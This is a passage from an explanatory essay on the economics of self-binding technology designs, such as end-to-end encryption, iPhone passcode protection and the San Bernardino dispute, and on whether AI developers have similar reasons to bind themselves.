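# Why technology firms adopt self-binding designs, and whether AI developers have the same reasons

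## What self-binding designs are, and how a firm can gain by limiting itself

A self-binding design is a technical design that a firm uses to remove its own ability to do something it could otherwise do or be made to do. In two familiar examples from consumer technology, WhatsApp carries messages it cannot read, and Apple sells phones it cannot unlock. Both firms gave up some of their provider access, meaning the ability to read, search or hand over their users' data.

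That choice needs explaining because access is valuable. Advertisers pay for what a firm knows about its users, and engineers use the same data to fix and improve products. Access also lets a firm comply with legal demands, which are warrants, subpoenas, court orders or discovery requests that require it to produce data or give help. The competing explanations are that firms wanted to win customers, to answer fewer legal demands, or to reduce their liability for data that might be stolen. AI developers now hold very large stocks of private conversations and considerable power over the models they release, but whether any of these reasons applies to them is an open question.

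### How the provider loses the key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can unscramble it. An ordinary web service encrypts the traffic between a user and its own servers, but it holds a key and can read that traffic. With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating users hold the keys, so the provider cannot read the messages it carries.

In outline, when Alice installs a messaging app, her phone generates two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the phone and a public key that the app uploads to the provider's directory. Bob's phone does the same. To write to Bob, Alice's phone fetches his public key and combines it with her private key to compute a secret that only the two phones share. In the classic version of the method, everyone uses the same large prime *p* and base *g*. Alice's private key is a number *a* and her public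 key is *g*^*a* mod *p* (the remainder after dividing by *p*); Bob's are *b* and *g*^*b* mod *p*. Alice raises Bob's public key to the power *a*, Bob raises hers to the power *b*, and both get *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*. The provider has both public keys, but nobody has published a practical way to compute the shared secret from them when the numbers are large enough. Alice's phone scrambles the message with a key derived from that secret, the provider's servers deliver it, and Bob's phone unscrambles it. The provider still learns who wrote to whom and when.

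The weak point is the directory of public keys. A provider could give Alice a false public key for Bob, keep the matching private key, and use it to read her messages before passing them on. Apple stated in 2013 that it could not decrypt conversations on iMessage, its messaging service. Security researchers then showed that Apple could eavesdrop without the user knowing, as The Intercept recalled a year later. Some apps let users compare keys with each other to detect a false one, but the provider also writes the app that displays the keys. *Cryptography, Trust and Privacy*, by Balsa, Nissenbaum and Park, centres its analysis on this difficulty.

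Phones pose a different problem because the data is stored on a device that the attacker may have in hand. Every iPhone processor contains a unique number, burned in at manufacture, of which Apple keeps no record. Just Security's *Smartphone “Backdoors” and Open Computing*, an essay from 2014, explains how Apple could still open phones for the police. Up to version 7 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, the phone protected text messages, photos, videos, contacts, audio recordings and call history with a key that depended on the burned-in number alone. Apple could not read that number out of the chip, but the phone would run any start-up software that carried Apple's signature. Given a phone and a warrant, Apple loaded its own start-up program, which made the chip decrypt those files without asking for a passcode. Apple could not decrypt email or the data of third-party apps this way, because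 their keys already depended on the passcode as well, which Apple did not know.

With iOS 8 Apple extended that stronger protection to most of the remaining categories. The change used existing kinds of encryption, and Just Security describes it as repairing a poor security design rather than closing a "backdoor". Combining the passcode with the device's own number matters because a passcode alone is weak. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, and a computer working on a copy of the data could quickly try them all. According to Apple's security guide, the combination forces an attacker to make every guess on that device, where a deliberately long calculation slows each attempt. Limits on the number of wrong guesses add further protection, but Apple writes the software that enforces them, and in 2016 the FBI sought to make it write a version without them.

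The main steps came between 2011 and 2023. Apple launched iMessage, with end-to-end encryption, in 2011. When it released iOS 8 in September 2014, it said it was "not technically feasible" to answer warrants for data on phones running the new system (Rayman, *Apple*, 2014). At about the same time, Google announced that Android phones would turn on encryption by default, which had been optional since 2011. WhatsApp finished rolling out end-to-end encryption in April 2016. In December 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most data in iCloud, its online storage service, including backups, for which Apple had previously held the keys. Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023.

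### What an AI developer could give up

A messaging company that wants to bind itself has one obvious thing to give up, access to the content of messages, while an AI developer has at least three and can give up one without giving up the others.

An AI developer could give up access to users' conversations. It cannot simply copy WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, because a model has to process a question to answer it, and the model usually runs on machines the developer owns or rents. The nearest equivalent is confidential computing, which runs software in sealed hardware that is meant to keep the machine's operator from seeing the data. The hardware can also prove to a user which software is running. A developer could also ship a model small enough to run on the user's own device.

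An AI developer could give up power over deployed copies of a model by publishing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever holds the weights can run or change the model. A developer that keeps them on its own servers has full developer control, the power to monitor, change, restrict or withdraw the model after release. Once it publishes them, it loses that control over every downloaded copy. Software firms have made a comparable move for commercial reasons. Niculescu, Wu and Xu (2017) describe a firm that opens its technology platform to rivals as voluntarily inviting competition into its own market.

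The developer could instead train the model to refuse certain requests no matter who sends them, including the developer itself. Such a trained disposition (a tendency that training gives to an AI model) binds the developer only loosely while it still holds the weights, since it can retrain the model.

A developer can do any one of these without the others. Confidential computing would hide conversations from the developer but still let it withdraw the model. Publishing weights doesn't protect the privacy of customers who keep using the developer's own service. A model that refuses improper orders from its developer can still run on servers where staff read every conversation. A good reason for giving up one power may therefore not be a reason for giving up another, and the locked phone is a much closer precedent for hiding conversations than for building a model that refuses improper orders.

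### Why a limit can raise profits

Customers who expect a firm to exploit them later will pay less now, or stay away. Suppose a service is worth $10 to a customer (the figures are invented). Once the firm has her messages, it can exploit them, which earns the firm $3 and costs her $7. If she foresees this, she will pay at most $3 for the service, and the firm will earn $6, half from her fee and half from her data. If the firm makes exploitation impossible, she will pay up to $10. The firm can therefore earn $4 more by giving up the ability to exploit her messages, because the harm she expected lowered her fee by more than her data was worth to the firm.

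In general, let *v* be the value of the service, *h* the harm the customer expects and *g* the firm's gain from exploiting her. The unbound firm earns *v* − *h* + *g* and the bound firm earns *v*, so binding is more profitable when *h* is greater than *g*. A promise of good behaviour alone is not enough, because the customer knows the firm could still gain $3 by exploiting her after she signs up. The result also depends on her foresight. If she expects a harm of only $1, she will pay $9 and the firm will collect another $3 from her data, making $12 rather than the $10 it would earn if bound.

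In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) analyze a version of this problem involving prices. A monopolist launches a new product that customers must spend money to adopt. Once they have spent it, the monopolist can raise the price, so customers who anticipate this are reluctant to adopt. They show that when these setup costs are large, the monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to face a competitor later, which it does by arranging for another firm to supply the same product ("second-sourcing"). When setup costs are small, it can typically do as well without the commitment. People on a messaging service are similarly tied to it by the contacts, groups and years of history they have built up there. If the reasoning carries over from prices to privacy, a commitment should be worth more to a firm the harder it is for its customers to leave.

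The general theory of such moves is older. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became a chapter of Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In a short memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled thinking of the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. In one of the essay's examples, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

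Some of Schelling's other examples are closer to a locked phone. Trucks carried signs stating that the driver did not control the alarm and lock, and banks fitted time locks to their vaults. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who cannot open the door. Apple's 2014 statement about warrants follows the same logic, with a government in place of the robber. The comparison is about incentives, not about who is in the right.

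For customers, the same design serves as a promise. Schelling observed that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company needs that right to borrow or sign a contract, because others will not believe its promises if nobody can sue it. Where no court can enforce an agreement, the parties may have to alter what the agreement covers. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to ruin it for that purpose, and firms that agree to stay out of each other's markets may have to redesign their products so that the products will not sell there. A firm that adopts end-to-end encryption likewise changes its product because its word would not be enough.

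Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished credible commitments, which support exchange between partners, from credible threats, which pre-empt an advantage in a contest between rivals. Both appear mainly alongside irreversible investments. Williamson thought that commitments generally serve efficiency and that pre-emptive investments are commonly antisocial. Encryption is hard to classify this way because the same engineering reassures the customer and forestalls the police. This may partly explain why firms and governments describe it so differently.

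Williamson's main device was the hostage, something of value that a party stands to lose if it misbehaves. A firm can gain by posting one. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985), a supplier that must invest in special equipment charges a buyer less if the buyer agrees to pay a penalty for cancelling. The book also describes how a franchise chain may require franchisees to rent their premises from it on short leases, so that one who skimps on quality can lose the site and the money sunk into it. Williamson argues that franchisees would set up something similar for themselves if the chain did not, because each of them suffers when another spoils the brand.

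*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) uses a simple game to show how large a hostage must be. A customer decides whether to trust a firm, and if she does, the firm decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that the firm gets 0 if she stays away, 20 if it honours her trust, and 29 if it abuses it. She can see that the firm would gain more by abusing her trust, so she stays away, and both are worse off than if she had trusted the firm and it had honoured that trust. Now suppose the firm first posts a hostage that it forfeits if it abuses her trust. If the hostage is worth more than 9 to the firm, honouring her trust becomes the better choice. She can see that too, so the sale goes through. In general, the hostage's value to the firm (*K*) must exceed the payoff from abusing trust (*T*) minus the payoff from honouring it (*R*), or *K* > *T* − *R*.

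Encryption removes the firm's ability to cheat, whereas a hostage only penalizes cheating. A hostage therefore works only while the temptation to cheat stays below *K*, and that temptation can grow if the firm moves into advertising or a government threatens it with something worse than losing the hostage. With encryption, the size of the temptation no longer matters. In a richer version of the game, Raub includes a type of player who has no opportunity to abuse trust, but the customer cannot see which type she is facing.

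### The conditions

A limit therefore has to be visible to the people it is meant to influence. Schelling called a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can fully see and understand it. Encryption often fails this test, since a message looks the same on the screen whether or not the company can read it. Balsa and colleagues cite studies in which people who use encrypted apps every day do not understand how encryption works or what it protects them from. They conclude that encryption moves much, but not all, of the trust in the provider to a wider community of security and privacy experts, whose judgement the public accepts on trust. A firm can still benefit from binding itself this way, but it relies on these experts to convince the public.

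The limit also has to be hard to reverse, and the usual claims for encryption overstate how well it meets this condition. WhatsApp has stated that it has no ability to see the content of messages. Balsa and colleagues reply that it does, because it controls the app's code and could use an update to switch the encryption off or open a side channel. Schelling had noticed the same weakness in the bet over the house, where the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer, so the bet only moves the negotiation to the third party. With encrypted products, the firm's own software team can grant the release, and a government may direct its pressure there. Irreversibility is thus a matter of degree. An update that removes encryption takes engineering work and has to reach users' phones, and outside researchers may notice it when it does. A revocable promise, such as a policy or a published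 principle, is easier to reverse because the firm can drop it by its own decision.

Customers have good reason not to trust such promises fully. Williamson's general rule, from a 2005 lecture, is that we should expect a party to abandon the spirit of an agreement once the gain from doing so exceeds the discounted value of continuing the relationship. Promises about data still have some value, though. When the online retailer Toysmart went bankrupt in 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission blocked it from selling customer information that its privacy policy had promised never to share. *Competing with Privacy* (Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane, 2015) cites the case to justify an assumption its model depends on, that a firm cannot increase its exploitation of data after collecting it. A firm can make that assumption true by adopting a self-binding design.

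Their model is most useful on the remaining condition, that buyers must value the limit. A customer who values a service at *v* decides how much information *y* to give a firm that charges a price *p* and exploits information at level *d*, for instance by targeting advertisements. Her benefit is *v* · *y* · (1 − *y* − *d*) − *p*. She does best by setting *y* = (1 − *d*)/2, so the more the firm exploits, the less information she gives it. A monopolist's best choice depends on *V*, the valuation of its least keen customer. If *V* is 1 or more, the firm earns most by exploiting nothing and charging *V*/4. If *V* is below 1, it earns most by exploiting information at level (1 − *V*)/(2 − *V*) and charging less. With *V* = 0.5, that level is one third, and the firm earns about 0.167 per customer, against 0.125 if it exploited nothing and charged the highest price that all its customers would pay.

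When two firms offer the same service and exploit customer data equally, they can compete only on price, and their profits fall to zero. Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane find that firms therefore usually choose different levels of exploitation. One exploits little or no data and charges for the service, while the other exploits a lot and in most cases subsidises its customers. Either can be the more profitable. In this model, a firm may offer privacy because its rival does not, and more intense competition does not necessarily produce more privacy. The model assumes that customers know what firms do with their data and act on it, which is optimistic.

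### A test, with invented numbers

These considerations fit into one inequality. A firm gains by binding itself if

D + S + L > A + F + R

The left side is the total gain from binding, and the right side is the total cost. The figures below are for an imaginary firm over one year.

| Term | What it measures | Invented figures | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Added demand | 4% more customers on a base of 10 million, at a $20 margin each | $8m |
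| S | Saved handling of legal demands | 20,000 demands at $150 each | $3m |
| L | Avoided liability | 2% chance of a breach costing $200m | $4m |
| A | Lost value of access | Advertising, analysis and product improvement | $9m |
| F | Lost features | Search, account recovery and the like | $3m |
| R | Expected retaliation by governments | Fines, bans and lost contracts, weighted by their likelihood | $2m |

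The left side comes to $15m and the right side to $14m, so the firm gains $1m by binding itself. No single motive accounts for the decision. Added demand alone falls $6m short of the costs, and the firm would keep its access if any one of D, S and L dropped to zero. A real firm in this position could truthfully say of any of the three that it would not have acted without it, so the reason its executives mention may be only part of the explanation.

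Because the margin is thin, the gain also depends on visibility. The firm gets S and L whether or not anybody believes in the encryption, but D depends on customers believing in it. If they suspect that an update could undo the design, and discount its value by more than one-eighth, D drops below $7m and the firm no longer gains.

A revocable promise is worth much less to the firm. Suppose customers give it a quarter of the credit they would give a self-binding design, so that it earns $2m of D instead of $8m. It earns nothing under S or L, because the firm still holds the data and must still produce it on demand and guard it against thieves. The features can stay and governments have no cause to retaliate, so F and R also disappear. But if keeping the promise means leaving the data unused, the firm still forgoes the $9m of A and ends the year $7m worse off than if it had promised nothing.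 At these figures the promise is profitable only for a firm that intends to break it, and customers who work that out will give it less than a quarter of the credit.

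## The view that encryption was adopted to win and keep customers

On this view, firms bound themselves mainly to gain added demand, the D of the inequality above, and any savings on legal demands or liability were secondary. Apple is the best example. It earns most of its money from hardware sold at premium prices, so it loses little by being unable to read what people keep on their phones, while a firm that sells targeted advertising could lose a great deal. Elmer-DeWitt (2016), in *About Those 1,793 Apple Ads That Don't Mention Encryption*, describes Apple's position using the analyst Ben Thompson's term "strategy credit", which means an easy decision that makes a company look good beside rivals who would have to give something up to match it.

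On the privacy page it published with iOS 8 in September 2014, Apple wrote, "Unlike our competitors, Apple cannot bypass your passcode". Tim Cook, its chief executive, told customers in an introduction to Apple's privacy policies that people who use free online services are the product rather than the customer. He wrote that Apple sells "great products" and does not build profiles from customers' email or browsing to sell to advertisers.

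Google responded almost at once. Apple announced its change on the evening of Wednesday 17 September, and a reading list in New America's *The #CryptoDebate is Coming* dates the Washington Post's report on default encryption for Android to the next day. The feature already existed, so Google only had to change a default. The timing suggests that Google did not want to sell the less secure phone. The change did little harm to its advertising business, since encrypting a phone's storage doesn't hide what the owner sends to Google's own services. In early 2015, however, after encryption had slowed some phones, Google stopped requiring manufacturers to turn it on in new Android 5 devices. It restored the requirement only with the next version, for phones fast enough to run encryption well.

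### The Snowden disclosures and foreign sales

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained user data from nine American internet companies, including Apple and Google. The disclosures gave foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere, and Apple made about 62% of its sales abroad in its 2014 financial year. A Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *Apple Will No Longer Unlock Most iPhones, iPads For Police* reported that the iOS 8 change came as technology companies were trying to blunt allegations that they had helped the government too readily.

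The estimates of lost sales were large but based on little evidence. Castro (2013) put the loss at $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. The lower figure was based on the assumption that American providers of online computing would lose about 10% of the foreign market to rivals, and the higher figure on the assumption that they would lose 20%. Part of the evidence was a survey by an industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance, in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. James Staten, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016. His estimate also included losses from American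 customers who might leave and losses to providers in other countries whose governments spied too.

In 2015, Forrester cut its forecast to $47 billion, while the think tank raised its own to well above $35 billion without giving a new figure. Some firms did lose business. Germany's government ended a contract with the telecoms company Verizon in 2014, and Cisco, which makes network equipment, said the disclosures had hurt it somewhat in China. But Amazon's cloud sales grew from $4.6 billion in 2014 to $12.2 billion in 2016, and Apple's sales in Greater China rose by 84% in its 2015 financial year. Amazon and Apple might have grown even faster without Snowden's disclosures, so their growth does not rule out losses, but it is hard to reconcile with the largest loss forecasts.

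The forecasts matter more than the actual losses for judging motive, because executives in 2014 had only the forecasts. Fear of losing foreign customers could have motivated Apple even if the fear turned out to be exaggerated. But it cannot fully explain Apple's use of encryption, because iMessage had end-to-end encryption in 2011, two years before the Snowden disclosures. The disclosures better explain why firms extended encryption so quickly afterwards and publicized it so heavily.

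### San Bernardino as an argument about motive

Officials complained about the marketing from the start. In September 2014 James Comey, then FBI director, said Apple and Google were "marketing something expressly to allow people to place themselves above the law", according to MacRumors' *FBI Concerned With New Default Encryption Settings in iOS and Android Devices*. The complaint reached a court seventeen months later.

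On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that Farook's employer, the county, had issued to him, and the county agreed to a search. The phone was locked, and if a certain setting was on, it would destroy its encryption keys after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to supply software that would let the FBI keep guessing. She acted under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to exercise their jurisdiction. Apple said publicly that it would oppose the order.

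Three days later the Department of Justice asked the court to enforce it. The department's *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) said that Apple's refusal appeared to rest on concern for its "business model and public brand marketing strategy". It cited, in a footnote, the "Unlike our competitors" passage from Apple's website. Apple replied on a public question-and-answer page that this was "absolutely not" its reason, as MacRumors' *Apple Says Opposing FBI is 'Absolutely Not' a 'Marketing Strategy'* reported. Apple said that the technique, once created, could open any number of phones, and that criminals would relentlessly try to steal it.

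In March the government's lawyers went further, blaming Apple's "deliberate marketing decision" to build products that the government could not search even with a warrant (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *In fight over locked iPhone, justice officials push back against Apple*, 2016). They also wrote that Apple had blocked requests from the police and "advertised that feature to sell its products" (quoted in Techdirt's *Apple Tells Court That The DOJ Is Lying About It Advertising*, 2016). Apple's general counsel, Bruce Sewell, said that in 30 years he had not seen a brief more intended to smear the other side.

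Apple and the government each had a legal reason to describe Apple's motive as they did, so neither account is strong evidence by itself. Under *United States v. New York Telephone*, a 1977 Supreme Court decision, a judge weighs how far removed a company is from the matter, how heavy a burden the order would impose, and how necessary the company's help is. A commercial motive suited the government's case. The Department of Justice (2016) argued in its March brief that damage to a brand is not an undue burden, and cited a telephone company that had lost despite warning that it could not operate if the public saw it as an extension of law enforcement. A principled motive suited Apple, which relied on another passage of the 1977 decision, about whether the help requested was "offensive" to the company.

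Ferrini (2016), who oversaw Apple's advertising, swore in *Declaration of Robert Ferrini in Support of Apple Inc.'s Reply* that no Apple advertisement since the introduction of iOS 8 had promoted the ability of its software to block requests from law enforcement. He stated that Apple had placed approximately 1,793 advertisements worldwide in that time, 627 of them in the United States, across print, television, online, cinema, radio and billboards, and that people had seen them an estimated 253 billion times.

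Ferrini's count is a good answer to the claim that Apple advertised resistance to the police as a selling point, because somebody should have been able to produce such an advertisement if it existed. But the government's February charge was about Apple's business model and brand, which a count of paid advertisements does not settle. The count leaves out Apple's website, where the government had found its evidence, and Cook's public letters and interviews. It also would not have included an advertisement that praised the iPhone's privacy or encryption in general terms. Ferrini dated iOS 8 to October 2014, some weeks after its release, so a count that began then would miss the launch. Elmer-DeWitt remarked that Apple hardly needed to pay for such advertising when the government was providing it.

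Apple later advertised privacy on a large scale. In January 2019, during the industry's main trade show, it put up a billboard in Las Vegas with the message that what happens on your iPhone stays on your iPhone. A campaign with the slogan "Privacy. That's iPhone." followed that spring. These advertisements show that Apple's executives came to think privacy would sell phones, though they do not prove what the executives had in mind in 2014.

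In its reply brief, Apple (2016) called the marketing charge "reckless and unfounded" and cited two people from outside the company. Comey had told Congress that he did not question Apple's motive, and a New York judge in a similar case had rejected the government's claim that Apple's objection was about public relations rather than conscience. Both were talking about Apple's refusal to help open a phone, so their statements don't settle why Apple designed the phone as it did. A company could easily design a product to please its customers and later defend it on principle.

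If Apple resisted in order to please American customers, it took a risk. In a poll of 1,002 adults that February, the Pew Research Center found that 51% thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. Even iPhone owners leaned towards unlocking it, by 47% to 43%. Apple may have cared more about the buyers who felt strongly, or about those abroad. The government thought Apple paid attention to foreign markets, and told the court that the company's accommodations to China gave it "access to a huge, and growing, market", in a passage quoted by TheLawyerMag.

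No court decided the question. On 28 March the government reported that it had got into the phone without Apple's help, and Pym vacated her order the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*.

### Repairing weak security

Some security specialists thought the argument about marketing missed the point. That argument had begun in 2014, when the law professor Orin Kerr criticized the iOS 8 change in the Washington Post. Kerr reasoned that because Apple already demanded a warrant before it would decrypt a phone, losing the ability to do so could matter only when the police had one. He wrote that the change "only stops lawful investigations with lawful warrants", as quoted by PogoWasRight.

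Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied in Slate, in an article reprinted as the Daily Herald's *Is Apple picking a fight with the U.S. government?*. He argued that Apple was keeping out everyone who might want the data, the police along with hackers, malicious insiders and hostile foreign governments. To retain its access, Apple might have to store a master key, or a key for every phone it sold, in a guarded room cut off from the internet, and watch its own staff for abuse. Foreign governments would also ask for access, and Green recalled that BlackBerry had built a "lawful intercept" system for India after rumours that India would ban its messaging service.

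Julian Sanchez, who wrote the Just Security essay, agreed that Apple was repairing a weakness, and quoted the iPhone security expert Jonathan Zdziarski, who said that iOS 8 had "finally" reached what most experts would consider acceptable. Sanchez also suspected that Apple was happy to let people believe it had removed a backdoor for the police, because that made a better story than fixing a bad design. Welty, in *Is Apple Intentionally Crippling Law Enforcement Access to Digital Evidence?*, observed that Apple's "proud touting" made the change seem intended to impede the police. Kerr soon softened his view, and Schneier (2014), in *iPhone Encryption and the Return of the Crypto Wars*, reported that Kerr had come to see the matter as a trade-off between technology and law.

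The technical history favours Green and Sanchez on what Apple did. Apple applied an existing protection to more of the phone's data, as an engineer closing a gap would. But it may also have had a commercial motive. Green warned that a theft of master keys could ruin Apple's reputation with business customers, and doubted that Apple would see "shareholder value" in unlocking phones for every country's police. People buy phones partly because they expect them to be secure, so a repair that is good engineering can also be good business. Green and Sanchez did refute the stronger claim that Apple built the feature to defy warrants.

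### WhatsApp's founders and Facebook

The customer explanation is harder to apply to WhatsApp. Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded it in 2009, charged some users a dollar a year and refused to carry advertising. In a 2012 blog post they explained that when advertising is involved, the user is the product, nearly the same terms Cook later used. Facebook agreed to buy the company in February 2014 for about $19 billion. WhatsApp began encrypting messages end to end that November, starting with Android phones, so most of the work took place under an owner that made its money from advertising.

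When WhatsApp finished rolling out encryption in April 2016, Koum wrote that the matter was personal. He had grown up in the Soviet Union, where people could not speak freely, and said this was one of the reasons his family had moved to America. He had told a similar story two years earlier to reassure users about the sale to Facebook, so it was also useful publicity. Still, WhatsApp hardly needed encryption to attract users. It had about a billion before the rollout finished, mostly because it was cheap and their friends were on it.

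The founders' later conduct is stronger evidence of conviction than their blog posts. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other account data with Facebook, partly to target advertisements better. Acton left in 2017, before he had received all of his Facebook shares, and so gave up about $850 million. He told Forbes in 2018 that Facebook wanted to put targeted advertisements in WhatsApp and sell businesses tools to reach its users, and that Facebook's managers had looked for ways to offer those businesses user analytics despite the encryption. He had proposed charging heavy users a small fee instead. Koum announced his departure in April 2018, after what the Washington Post described as disputes over data and attempts to weaken the encryption.

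Acton was already a billionaire several times over, so $850 million was a smaller sacrifice for him than it sounds. He also put $50 million into the foundation behind Signal, a non-profit messaging app. A founder who only wanted to win customers for WhatsApp would have had no reason to finance a competitor. The simplest explanation is that the founders wanted encryption for its own sake, and that Facebook tolerated it because the service kept growing and account data remained available. In June 2025 Meta (formerly Facebook) announced advertisements in a part of WhatsApp separate from private chats. It could target them by city, language and the channels people followed, without decrypting any messages.

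### Whether users reward encryption

Most people choose a messaging app because their friends use it. De Luca, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Expert and Non-Expert Attitudes towards (Secure) Instant Messaging*, surveyed 1,510 people online and interviewed 31 others, including security experts. Friends and family were the main influence, even among people who used apps sold as secure, and privacy played a minor part. Encryption may therefore have little effect on how many users a firm wins or keeps, as long as users' contacts don't switch apps.

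Many users also don't understand the protection that encryption gives them. In *Exploring User Mental Models of End-to-End Encrypted Communication Tools*, Abu-Salma, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) described a hypothetical encrypted app to 125 people. Three-quarters believed that unauthorized parties could read its messages, and about half thought that ordinary text messages and landline calls were at least as secure. The sample is small, but the result is a problem for any firm that hopes to charge for encryption, because customers will not pay for it if they think it doesn't work.

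Researchers who have asked what people would pay for privacy have found modest sums. In *The Value of Online Privacy*, Savage and Waldman (2013) asked 1,726 American smartphone users to choose between versions of apps that differed in price and in the data they demanded. They estimated from the choices that a typical user would make a one-time payment of $3.58 to hide the contents of text messages from an app, and $4.05 to hide a list of contacts. These estimates come from survey answers rather than purchases, so the true figures may be lower. At WhatsApp's old subscription price, $3.58 would have paid for more than three years. It is about half of one per cent of the price of a $649 iPhone, although Apple gives up so little by encrypting that even this could be worth having.

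How much people value privacy depends partly on whether they have it by default. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) offered 349 shoppers at a mall either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then let them swap. Of those who first received the anonymous card, 52% kept it. Of those who first received the $12 card, only about 10% gave up $2 for anonymity. If phones and messages work the same way, people who get encryption by default may come to value it and resent its removal, while very few will seek it out. The low uptake of optional encryption on Instagram fits this pattern. According to MacRumors, Meta offered encrypted messages there as an option from 2023, scheduled their removal for 8 May 2026, and said that very few people had opted in.

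Another experiment suggests that firms can gain trust without binding themselves. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) studied 3,108 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were about to receive $100 in bitcoin and had to choose a digital wallet. An offer of free pizza persuaded many students to hand over their friends' email addresses. Some students also saw reassuring information about encryption that was irrelevant to their choice of wallet. They became less likely to take steps to avoid surveillance, whatever they had said about valuing privacy. If talk of encryption reassures people this easily, a firm interested only in demand could skip the engineering work.

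Users did move in large numbers in January 2021. WhatsApp told them that month to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February or lose access, and many took this to mean that Facebook would read their messages. On 7 January Elon Musk told his followers on Twitter to use Signal. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated the downloads, in millions:

| App | Week before | 5 to 12 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
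| Signal | 0.285 | 17.8 |
| Telegram | 7.6 | 15.7 |
| WhatsApp | 12.7 | 10.6 |

Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said that 25 million people had joined in 72 hours. The rush is the best evidence that some users will act on privacy concerns. It alarmed WhatsApp, which postponed the deadline to 15 May and bought newspaper advertisements in India saying that it could not read private messages. By then WhatsApp was using encryption to keep customers, even if its founders had intended something else.

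Yet the rush was a reaction to Facebook's reputation, not a move towards better encryption. A firm's reputation is easier for people to judge than its cryptography. WhatsApp and Signal use the same encryption method, and Telegram does not encrypt ordinary chats end to end. The new policy mainly concerned messages to businesses and left personal chats encrypted. Most of the people who installed Signal did not leave WhatsApp for good, since they could keep both apps, and WhatsApp had more than three billion monthly users by 2025. The AI developer Anthropic also had a burst of consumer support in 2026, and those few weeks may likewise not show lasting demand.

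Firms and governments have cited customer demand more confidently than the direct evidence justifies. Executives may have overestimated what customers would pay, or cared most about a minority such as corporate buyers. They may also have had other reasons for adopting encryption, including the resistance to surveillance that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein attributes to large technology firms.

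### The 2024 antitrust complaint

If Apple uses privacy to sell iPhones, it has a reason to withhold privacy where sharing it would help a rival. The Justice Department, 15 states and the District of Columbia accused Apple of doing this in March 2024, when they sued it for monopolizing smartphone markets. The department's lawyers called Apple's privacy and security justifications "an elastic shield" that stretches or contracts to suit the company's interests. One of their examples was that Apple makes Google the default search engine in its browser, in return for billions of dollars a year, although more private search engines exist.

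Their main example was texting between iPhones and Android phones. Apple's Messages app used the encrypted iMessage service between iPhone users, but it sent messages to Android phones as ordinary texts, which the phone companies could read. Apple's own customers therefore lost protection whenever they texted a friend who had an Android phone. The complaint included an internal message in which an Apple executive worried that iMessage on Android would remove an obstacle to iPhone families "giving their kids Android phones". In December 2023 Apple had also blocked Beeper Mini, an app that let Android users send encrypted iMessages, saying that it exposed users to spam and other risks.

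Apple said that the lawsuit was "wrong on the facts and the law" and would threaten the qualities that set its products apart. When it asked the court to dismiss the case, it argued that the law does not require a company to open its technology to competitors on the terms they prefer. Apple has long said that its security comes from its close control of hardware and software.

Such arguments can be both sincere and self-serving. Landis, Bietti and Park (2026), in *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments*, examined how firms used security in their defence in 14 European competition cases where regulators required them to make their products work with those of rivals. They warn regulators not to accept security as a pretext, but also not to underestimate how hard it is to secure systems that different companies build. They add that the industry's earlier arguments against weakening encryption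 "may well have served the companies' business interests as well".

Technical difficulty does little to explain why Apple left text messages between iPhones and Android phones unencrypted. WhatsApp and Signal had carried encrypted messages between the two for years, so Apple could have done the same. Its decision makes sense if encryption was a reason to buy an iPhone and to persuade one's family to buy them too. That supports the customer explanation, but it is less flattering than Apple's advertising suggests, because Apple was trying to win customers by leaving some of their messages unprotected.

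In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the case. By then Apple had begun to change its position on messaging. In September 2024 it added RCS, the successor to ordinary text messaging, to iPhones, at first without end-to-end encryption between iPhones and Android phones. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, published a standard for adding that encryption in March 2025, and Apple, which had helped develop the standard, promised to adopt it. Apple began testing the feature in a beta version of iOS in February 2026.

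## The view that firms wanted fewer government demands to answer

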